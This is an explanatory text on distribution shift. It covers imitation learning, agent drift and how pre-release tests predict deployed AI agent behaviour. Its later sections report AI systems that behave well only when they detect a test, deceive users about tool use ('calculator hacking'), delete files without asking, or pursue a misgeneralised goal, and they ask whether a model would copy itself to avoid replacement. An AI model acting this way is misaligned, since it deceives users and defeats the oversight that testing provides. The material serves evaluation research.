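The two-town argument no longer applies once the hospital learns some of the town's outcomes, because outcomes are distributed differently in Town A and Town B. A modest random sample of outcomes is often enough to detect a large change.

Let p₀ be the error rate that the covariate shift assumption implies and p₁ the higher rate that the hospital wants to be able to detect. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the required number of labels is about

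$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

This gives about 120 patients for a rise of 10 points, from 22.5% to 32.5%. A rise to 36.5%, as in Town B, takes about 60, and a rise of 5 points takes about 450.

These figures treat the 22.5% as exact, but the hospital has to estimate it from its own records. With 10,000 records, the number of labels needed to detect a 10-point rise grows only to about 130. With 1,000 records, it grows to about 1,000 labels, because the estimate's standard error of 3.8 points is large compared with the rise. The hospital also needs accurate importance weights, since a poor estimate of the town's age mix could produce the same discrepancy as a change in the conditional distribution.

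Testing each age group separately also catches changes that cancel out in the overall error rate, but it takes more labels. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% among old patients alone takes labels for about 140 of them, if the hospital's rate is known. Testing ten such groups, with a stricter threshold to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, would take about 250 patients per group, or 2,500 in all. With hundreds of covariates, no realistic sample would be large enough to check every combination of values.

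Recalibration may need fewer labels, because it can mean adjusting only one or two numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a result by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled deployment examples recovered most of the lost calibration. An error rate of 22.5% estimated from 50 labels would still have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

If labels are scarce, the hospital can instead assume a limit on how much the conditional distribution has changed. If the error rate among old patients is at most 10 points higher in the town, and the rate among young patients is no higher, the deployment error is at most 22.5% + 0.7 × 10% = 29.5%. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) develops bounds of this kind for language models, based on how strongly unobserved variables affect the outcome. Unlabelled data cannot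 determine that strength, but deployment labels allow inferences about it.

The labelled patients have to be a random sample of those the model will serve, not just the ones who return for a check-up. Labels also reflect only the period when they were collected, so nobody could tell from last year's sample that the rehabilitation clinic had since closed. The hospital has never treated patients over 90. Labels from the town would show how often the model is wrong for these patients, but they could not be used to test the covariate shift assumption because the hospital has no outcomes to compare them with.

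## Systems whose own actions change their inputs

A system that acts affects its later inputs, unlike a risk model that only makes predictions and has no effect on which patients arrive at the hospital. If a self-driving car steers slightly too far left, its camera shows a different piece of road a second later. The deployment inputs then depend on the model, so the last premise of the guarantee fails even if the conditional distribution of labels given inputs stays the same.

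### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a system on records of an expert doing a task, such as a person driving or a strong language model fixing software. Each record pairs a state (the situation the expert faced) with the action the expert took. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every state. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this method treats training and test data as independent draws from one distribution, although the learned policy influences the states it will later face.

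The covariate shift assumption can hold exactly here. In a given state, a driver would do the same thing no matter who had steered the car there, if the recorded state includes everything the driver reacts to. Overlap is less likely to hold, because a good driver rarely drifts to the edge of the road and the records therefore contain few examples of steering back from it.

Reweighting the records would require the weights

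$$w(s)=\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)}$$

where d_π* is the distribution of states that the expert visits and d_π the distribution that the learned policy π visits. The numerator depends on the policy that the weights are supposed to help train, and training with the weights changes it again. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call this a "chicken-or-egg problem".

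### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε_t be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert at step t, in the states the expert reaches at that step, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the T steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
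2. After that mistake the policy may be anywhere. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost on all T − t + 1 steps that are left.
3. Adding up the possibilities, with J for the expected total cost, gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=T^2\varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives an informal version of this argument and adds that the extra cost can't exceed T.

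For an error rate of ε = 0.001 in the expert's states and T = 100 steps, the bound is 10 expected mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number would be Tε = 0.1. A policy that errs with the same probability at every step and never recovers from its first mistake would make about 4.9 mistakes on average. A policy can reach 10 if it errs with probability 10% on the first step and never again in the expert's states. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but one run in ten is wrong for all 100 steps. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the total number of steps, so it gives no guarantee for a policy that agrees with the expert on 99% of held-out steps.

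*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) credits the theorem to the 2010 paper and defines ε as the error on the expert's states, which held-out demonstrations measure. Spencer and colleagues restate the theorem with ε as the error on the learner's own states. The inequality still holds, but it is weaker than it needs to be. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, an error rate of 0.001 on the learner's own states means an average of exactly 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. The factor of T² comes from measuring the error on the expert's states and then running the policy on the states the learner reaches.

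### Expert labels on the learner's own states

A second theorem by Ross and colleagues covers policies with error ε on their own states:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, control passes from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Each handover changes the outcome only if the two disagree at that step, and a disagreement adds at most u to the total cost. On a wide road, where a driver can correct a bad turn within a few steps, u is small. Next to a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound no better than before.

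To get a low error on the learner's own states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor first policy may reach states that no later policy will visit. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error of at most ε_N + O(1/T) on the states it visits. Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class achieves on the states from all N rounds. It can be larger than the error on the demonstrations alone, because one policy must fit both ordinary driving and recoveries.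 In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

DAgger obtains new deployment labels each time the policy changes, instead of estimating weights. This requires an expert who remains available throughout training. If the expert is a human driver, they must quickly say how they would steer a car they aren't controlling.

### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues asked when the original demonstrations are enough. Their answer depends on two assumptions from earlier sections: a well-specified class and a bounded density ratio.

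| Regime | Does the class contain the expert's policy? | Largest ratio of learner's to expert's state density | Extra cost without further expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | Falls to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | At most C | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Up to T²ε |

With C = 20, u = 1 and the same ε and T as above, the extra cost of behaviour cloning in the Goldilocks regime is at most 2, instead of 10. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, aims to remove C by using a simulator to resolve the circular dependence between the policy and the weights. It runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the weights from the states visited, retrains on the weighted demonstrations, and repeats until the policy and weights converge. The extra cost is then at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated weights. But ε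 in this bound is the weighted error, and a misspecified policy class may contain no policy that makes it small.

ALICE's developers suspect that real applications often fall in the Goldilocks regime, but they couldn't demonstrate it on the usual benchmarks. On seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert runs each, behaviour cloning nearly always scored within the expert's margin of error. On a simulated two-legged walker, for instance, it averaged 5,349 points, compared with the expert's 5,496. These tasks are in the easy regime, so ALICE had nothing to improve. They also don't measure how badly behaviour cloning does on a real road.

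### Why the car keeps braking

Several teams working on self-driving cars found that a car that began to brake would keep braking. A policy could learn to do this because repeating the previous action usually matches what the driver does. If the driver switches between accelerating and braking once every 50 steps on average, repeating matches the driver on 98% of held-out steps. When the policy itself drives, the previous action is its own, so it never switches and a stopped car stays stopped.

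De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), attribute such failures to the policy learning the wrong cause for the expert's actions. For example, a policy trained on a driver who brakes for red lights learns to brake when it was already braking. They consider it a telltale symptom of this error when additional information, here the history of past actions, makes the deployed policy worse.

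Spencer and colleagues reply that the experiments they examined have no confounding, because the records contain every variable that influenced the expert. The demonstrations include moments when the light turns green and the driver releases the brake. Behaviour cloning would learn what to do at those moments if it had unlimited data covering every state and a policy class that could represent the driver's policy. They attribute the failure to limited data or a misspecified class. The learned policy makes few errors, but they occur at exactly those moments, and its own braking causes covariate shift by making such moments far more common than they were in training.

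Spencer and colleagues agree with de Haan and colleagues about one case, in which the expert reacts to something that isn't recorded. Suppose the driver brakes only for pedestrians, the camera cannot see them at night, and a pedestrian present at one step has a 95% chance of being present at the next. In the demonstrations, the driver brakes on 95% of the steps that follow braking. If the learned policy brakes by mistake on an empty road, the recorded input at the next step is the same as after braking for a pedestrian, but the driver would almost never brake. Spencer and colleagues call this covariate shift too. Under the strict definition it is a conditional shift, as with the unrecorded kidney disease, because the probability that the expert brakes given the recorded input has fallen from 95% to nearly zero.

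The dispute is partly about words and partly about whether the inputs are complete, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure. In both cases, it helps to have an expert label the states the learner reaches, as long as the expert can see the pedestrian.

### When the horizon stops mattering

The T² bound assumes nothing about the policy except its average error ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the usual training loss controls something more useful. The log loss of a whole demonstration is the sum of its losses at each step, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's entire sequence of actions. A low total therefore limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the run. For an expert who never randomises and n demonstrations, that chance is of the order log|Π|/n, where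 |Π| is the number of policies in the class. A departure can lose at most R, the largest total reward available in a run, so

$$J_{\text{expert}}-J_{\text{learner}}\lesssim\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

with J now standing for expected total reward. The horizon no longer appears, except through R. The older analysis has an additional factor of T. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, and up to one unit of reward on each of 100 steps, the new bound limits the loss to about 1.4 of 100 units, ignoring constants. The old one gives 138, which is no limit at all.

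The result holds only if the class contains the expert's policy, which puts it in the easy regime of Spencer and colleagues. The same parameters must also serve at every step, because using a separate policy for each step brings back the factor of T. If the expert randomises and every step carries reward, the loss can again grow with T² in the worst case, unless a further condition holds, similar to being able to recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert interactively, as DAgger does, can't improve on log loss in general without further assumptions about the class. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as the horizon grew. They still expect interactive methods to help in practice, for reasons that the theory's assumptions are too coarse to capture.

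All of this assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly most of the time. That is possible when the options are discrete, such as braking or accelerating, or choosing the next word. When a robot arm outputs a continuous force, the learner is always slightly wrong, producing 2.31 when the expert used 2.30, for example, so its "first mistake" comes at step 1. The outcome then depends on whether small deviations grow. If they grow by 10% a step, a deviation of one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

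Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow this way even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. They construct two systems, each with its own smooth expert, and assume too few demonstrations to tell which pair produced them. Each expert's steering keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well must therefore amplify errors in one of the two systems, where its error when it runs exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This holds for every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone. In a simulation of one such system, random actions and no action both eventually did better than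 every learned policy.

Changes to the policy or the data can avoid the limit that the theorem sets for stable systems. A policy can commit to several actions at a time, so feedback occurs less often, or choose actions with randomness that depends on the state, as the diffusion models common in robotics do. Both approaches reduced error in simulation. Plain behaviour cloning can also succeed if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, which is another form of overlap. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no policy or algorithm avoids exponential growth in error without more interaction or better data.

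### Language models that act over many turns

Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, and developers train them with log loss, so the favourable theory seems to apply. But developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one that it probably can't represent exactly. The student's input at each turn also includes everything it has already written and done, so an early misstep stays in the input for the rest of the task. Two studies measured the resulting drift in agents that fix software bugs. Both scored the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub.

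Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far the inputs themselves had moved:

1. They ran students with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the expert they had learned from (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), on ten problems, with 50 runs for each model.
2. At every turn, they used an embedding model to turn the whole history into a list of 4,096 numbers.
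3. They fitted normal distributions to groups of ten such lists and computed the Fréchet distance between student and expert, which grows as the means or the covariances move apart.

The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. It stayed very low between random subsets of the expert's own runs. Ten points are too few to estimate a distribution accurately in 4,096 dimensions, so the trend is more informative than the values. The distance compares only inputs, so it doesn't show that the student acts worse on the unfamiliar ones.

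Their remedy adapts DAgger. The student starts a task, and at a random turn within the first 30 the expert takes over and finishes it. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, removed those that repeated the same steps over and over, and trained on the expert's part alone. The 32-billion-parameter student gave these results:

| Additional training data | Problems solved |
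|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrections | 40.0% |
| The same mixture, also training on the student's own turns | 31.8% |
| The same mixture, keeping the repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The second and third rows use nearly the same number of runs, so the comparison is fair, but the difference is only 20 problems. An earlier model of the same size, trained on about 5,000 expert runs, scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it and 40.2% in its developers' report. The higher score is slightly above the corrected model's. The fourth row agrees well with the theory that the student's states are useful as inputs but the labels have to come from the expert. Copying the student's own actions as well removed almost all of the gain, though it made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter student.

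Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn a weighted coin decides whether student or teacher acts, and the teacher's share shrinks as training goes on. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter model, supplies a label at every turn, whoever acted. They tested the agents on 466 of the 500 problems:

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
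|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On-policy distillation lets the student act alone and uses the teacher's token probabilities to correct it. This method also trains the student on states it reaches itself, but a weak student's early runs mostly make no progress, so the teacher ends up correcting it in hopeless situations. The reinforcement learning baseline used only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the others, so its low scores are weak evidence about that method in general. Much of the improvement over the untrained 4-billion-parameter student came from learning to submit an answer. The student submitted one in 52% of runs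 before training and in about 98% after either plain imitation or DAgger.

Li and colleagues measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student and the teacher on histories that the student had produced. This is close to the error on the learner's own states in the uTε bound. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The rise would be expected if the student were moving away from the states in its data, but ordinary overfitting could also cause it. Measuring the same divergence on the teacher's histories would help distinguish the two explanations.

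Both remedies need an expert that can provide the right action in the student's situation, and such an expert is harder to find when the student is already the strongest model available. They also correct only the drift that the student causes within its training environment, but the student may be deployed in quite different environments.

### People who respond to predictions

A model can change its inputs without taking any action itself if people react to what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this performative prediction in a 2020 paper. Write D(θ) for the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model θ_S is performatively stable if

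$$\theta_S\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta_S)}\,[\ell(y,h_\theta(x))]$$

In words, retraining on the data that θ_S itself brings about gives θ_S back.

When people change inputs that cause the outcome, only P(X) changes. For example, if a lender charges less to applicants with little debt, some pay off their debts. If debt itself makes people default and their other circumstances stay the same, the risk of default at each level of debt does not change, so the covariate shift assumption holds. A well-specified model that has learned these risks correctly then needs no refitting, while a misspecified one, like the straight line fitted to a curve, may need refitting each time people respond.

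P(Y|X) also changes if people change an input that predicts the outcome but doesn't cause it. In the earlier lender example, suppose half the applicants initially wear Oxford shoes and 10% of these applicants default, compared with 30% of those in sneakers. Once everyone wears Oxfords, the default rate among Oxford wearers is 20%. A retrained model that learns this and still rates sneakers worse is stable, but only because nobody wears sneakers any more, so there is no new data to correct that rating. A model that ignores shoes would not be stable, because people would go back to their old shoes, which would then predict default again.

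A system's actions can also change P(Y|X) while the inputs stay the same. Suppose old patients have a 30% risk of complications without extra care, and a hospital gives more care to patients with higher predicted risks, which lowers the true risk by half a point for every point predicted. If the model predicts 30%, the actual rate is 15%. When the model is retrained to predict 15%, patients get less extra care and the rate rises to 22.5%. After the next retraining the rate is 18.75%, and the predictions eventually settle at 20%, where they match the outcomes. If the care lowered the risk by a full point for every point predicted, retraining would make the predictions alternate between 30% and 0% forever. The stable prediction of 20% is correct only while the extra care continues. If a manager misread it as a reason to end that care, the rate would return to 30%.

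## What test results show about AI agents in new environments

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Before releasing an agent, its developer counts how often it behaves harmfully in tests and uses this to estimate how often it will do so after release. The hospital made a similar inference from patient records, but inferences from test cases can fail in different ways.

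### From test cases to deployment

Let x be the complete input, meaning everything the model receives before it acts: the developer's instructions, the user's request, all earlier steps and the results from its tools. Let π(a|x) be the probability that the model takes action a, and H(x,a) the probability that this action causes harm. The harm rate in deployment is

$$R_{dep}=\sum_x p_{dep}(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,H_{dep}(x,a)$$

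Tests measure the same sum with p_test and H_test in place of p_dep and H_dep.

If we treat the action as the outcome, π is the conditional. It is the same in tests and deployment as long as the developer changes neither the model's parameters nor the way the software samples from its output probabilities. A patient's risk can depend on kidney disease that nobody recorded, but a model can respond only to what is in its input. The covariate shift assumption is therefore nearly free here. The inference needs three further premises:

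- The test cases cover the inputs that occur in deployment.
- The description used to match test cases with deployment omits nothing that the model responds to.
- The same action does the same harm in both places.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without causing harm. With 95% confidence, its harm rate on tasks from the same distribution is below 0.3%. If 5% of deployment tasks are of a kind the tests never included, and the rest match the tests, the limit rises to about 5.3%, and more test tasks of the old kinds can't bring it below 5%.

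Long inputs almost never recur exactly, so people group them under short descriptions such as "requests to clear out old files". The probability of a behavior given such a description can change between testing and deployment even when its probability given the complete input does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent handling these requests deletes files without asking in 1% of cases if the folder names suggest a test and in 20% otherwise. If such names appear in 90% of test cases and 5% of deployment cases, the agent deletes without asking in 2.9% of tests and 19% of deployment cases. Testers who recorded the folder names could correct for this by reweighting the test results to match how often such names appear in deployment. They couldn't do this if every test case contained such names, because the tests wouldn't show how the agent behaves without them.

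The third premise can fail even if the agent acts the same way in testing and deployment. Deleting a file in a test environment destroys nothing of value, so testers usually grade the action and not its consequences. But whether a deletion does harm can depend on facts outside the input, such as whether a backup exists. If testers assume a backup that many users lack, they will pass an action that causes harm in deployment.

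### Models that pass the same tests

Good test results also don't show which rule the model has learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. The earlier quadratics are a small example, since they all fitted every remaining training point but gave different predictions at x = 2.

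Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which the best predictor for the training distribution is wrong for deployment. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict cancer in the training data, so any accurate model would have used them. In an underspecified problem, a predictor that works in deployment may be among those with the best held-out score, but the training process does not favor it over the others.

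To distinguish structural failures from underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same pipeline repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which compare subgroups, shift the whole input distribution or alter individual inputs. If every version of a model gets worse by the same amount, the cause is probably structural. If versions with equal held-out scores perform differently on the stress tests, the pipeline is underspecified. The team found such differences in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A safety result for one trained model therefore may not hold for a retrained version, even if both have the same benchmark score.

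They trace the problem to a lack of overlap, meaning that inputs on which the competing rules disagree are missing from the training data or too rare to affect the score. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models early on, in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They added that designers often don't consider which unfamiliar situations a system will meet and, even when they do, struggle to specify every situation it should handle.

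### A game in which two goals coincide

Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave what they describe as the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They formally define a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the reward is low and the agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits an arbitrary policy.

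One well-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In testing, the researchers moved it to a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

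The rule that coins bring reward was the same in training and testing, so the covariate shift assumption held. The overlap condition failed, because in every training level, reaching the coin also meant reaching the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent failed much less often. With that mixture, no importance weight for the test levels exceeds 1/0.02 = 50.

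The agent may have learned to "run right", or it may have learned to run towards the tall wall beside the coin, though further experiments favoured the first explanation. In a maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Either choice was consistent with the training rewards, which fitted both "go to yellow" and "go to the line".

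*CoinRun* (2023) reproduced the result with agents trained on 100,000 levels. The standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding obstacles. The same work reports that an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without reward information from them, did turn back for the coin. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level. However, the variety needed in training depends on the task. In a second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until its target could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

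### Evidence from chat and evidence from agents

In many safety tests, a language model is given a few sentences describing a situation and asked what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are weak evidence of how agents built on the same model behave. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that assembles the model's inputs and carries out its actions. The scaffold changes the model's inputs, its available actions, how long it interacts with its surroundings and how it reasons. For example, a test question might be whether the model would copy itself if it were going to be replaced tomorrow. An agent would have to work out from emails and chat messages that it was going to be replaced, and nobody would list copying as an option.

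In the notation above, π is the same function in both cases, but the questionnaire samples it at inputs that deployment never produces. Language models also change their answers when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. If a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must be wrong about what the model would do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite some direct evidence. One study found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out inside a scaffold. In another, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in tasks that required it to act. This looks much like CoinRun, because training separated good behaviour from bad only in chat. Other studies they cite show that scaffolds make models more capable, which is weaker support for a claim about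 safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say the question is empirical and still open. Settling it would require comparing questionnaire scores with the behaviour of agents across many models and scaffolds.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) treat deployed behaviour as a function of the model, its scaffold and its context of use. They describe two clinical systems built on the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The second requires the model to ask about medical history, other medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The systems behave differently, but testing the model alone cannot reveal the difference.

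In 180 transcripts from three models and four scaffolds, the effect of a scaffold differed between models, so one measurement could not be applied to all of them. A scaffold meant to help users check the model's answers raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but left another's unchanged. None of the 16 benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited scored this kind of help. They accept model-level tests as evidence about the model but object to using them alone to support claims about a deployed system.

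Tests of the full system have a further weakness if the model can recognise them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers policies that respond to signals correlated with being tested. If every test contains such a signal, no finite set of tests can distinguish a policy that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only when the signal is present. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly described an evaluation and behave differently otherwise. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a policy, but not how often normal training does.

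Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find failures and bound behaviour under the conditions tested. His result also depends on a signal that reveals when the agent is being tested. Test inputs with the same distribution as deployment inputs could not provide that signal, which is a good reason to draw test cases from real use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

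1. Sample recent conversations between users and a model already in deployment, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds with automated graders.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

Researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production rates, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after that model's release. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

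OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the method would typically estimate a true rate of 10 in 100,000 as about 15 or 7. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. On the subset where it could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, it was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

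Simply predicting that rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked nearly as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. Those categories matter most, but a developer doesn't know in advance which they will be.

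The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. A faithful simulation would reproduce the production rate in this test. For the largest errors, most of the gap between the predicted and actual rates was already present here. Replacing GPT-5.4's conversations with those of its predecessor changed the estimated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

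The shift in users' inputs between versions was therefore the smaller problem. The researchers suspect that the larger problem came mainly from sampling replies with different software from that used in production, and they say they have since fixed this. So even the premise that should hold almost automatically in theory took engineering work to satisfy.

Replaying real conversations removed most signs of a test. GPT-5.2, asked to judge whether a record came from a test or from real use, labelled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, covering coding, mathematics and alignment, it did so 98.9% to 100% of the time. This difference limits how well the traditional tests can estimate behavior in production, even after reweighting. GPT-5.2 labelled about 94.6% of production conversations as real use, but at most 1.1% of the cases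 in any traditional group. The mean squared importance weight is therefore at least 0.946²/0.011, or about 81, so 1,000 test cases have an effective sample size of about 12 at best. Stress tests don't have to resemble ordinary use when they serve other purposes, such as finding out whether a dangerous failure is possible at all.

Agents are harder to simulate because their inputs include tool results. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 records of coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff. Another model was given a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record in 11.6% of cases at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable,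 once the simulator had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The original record helps less when the new model's actions differ greatly from those in the record.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. Replaying 100,000 public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 instead gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. The public conversations are older and less representative, which presumably explains part of the difference.

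The simulation also covers only one reply, which follows a conversation that an older model helped produce. It therefore can't show the new model's errors compounding over many steps, although simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. If a new model can do something earlier models couldn't, users may also make requests that appear in no past conversation.

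### Failures too rare to appear in tests

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before any test has produced one. They use a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A model may give a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts, so this probability is informative even if every sampled answer was harmless.

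The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, using the relationship log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

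Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the upper tail follows such a line. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1% (10⁻³). The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold step, to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and 1.69 for one in 100,000. The forecast for one query in 100,000 is therefore an elicitation probability of at least 2%.

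Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of queries can change the forecast considerably.

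Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

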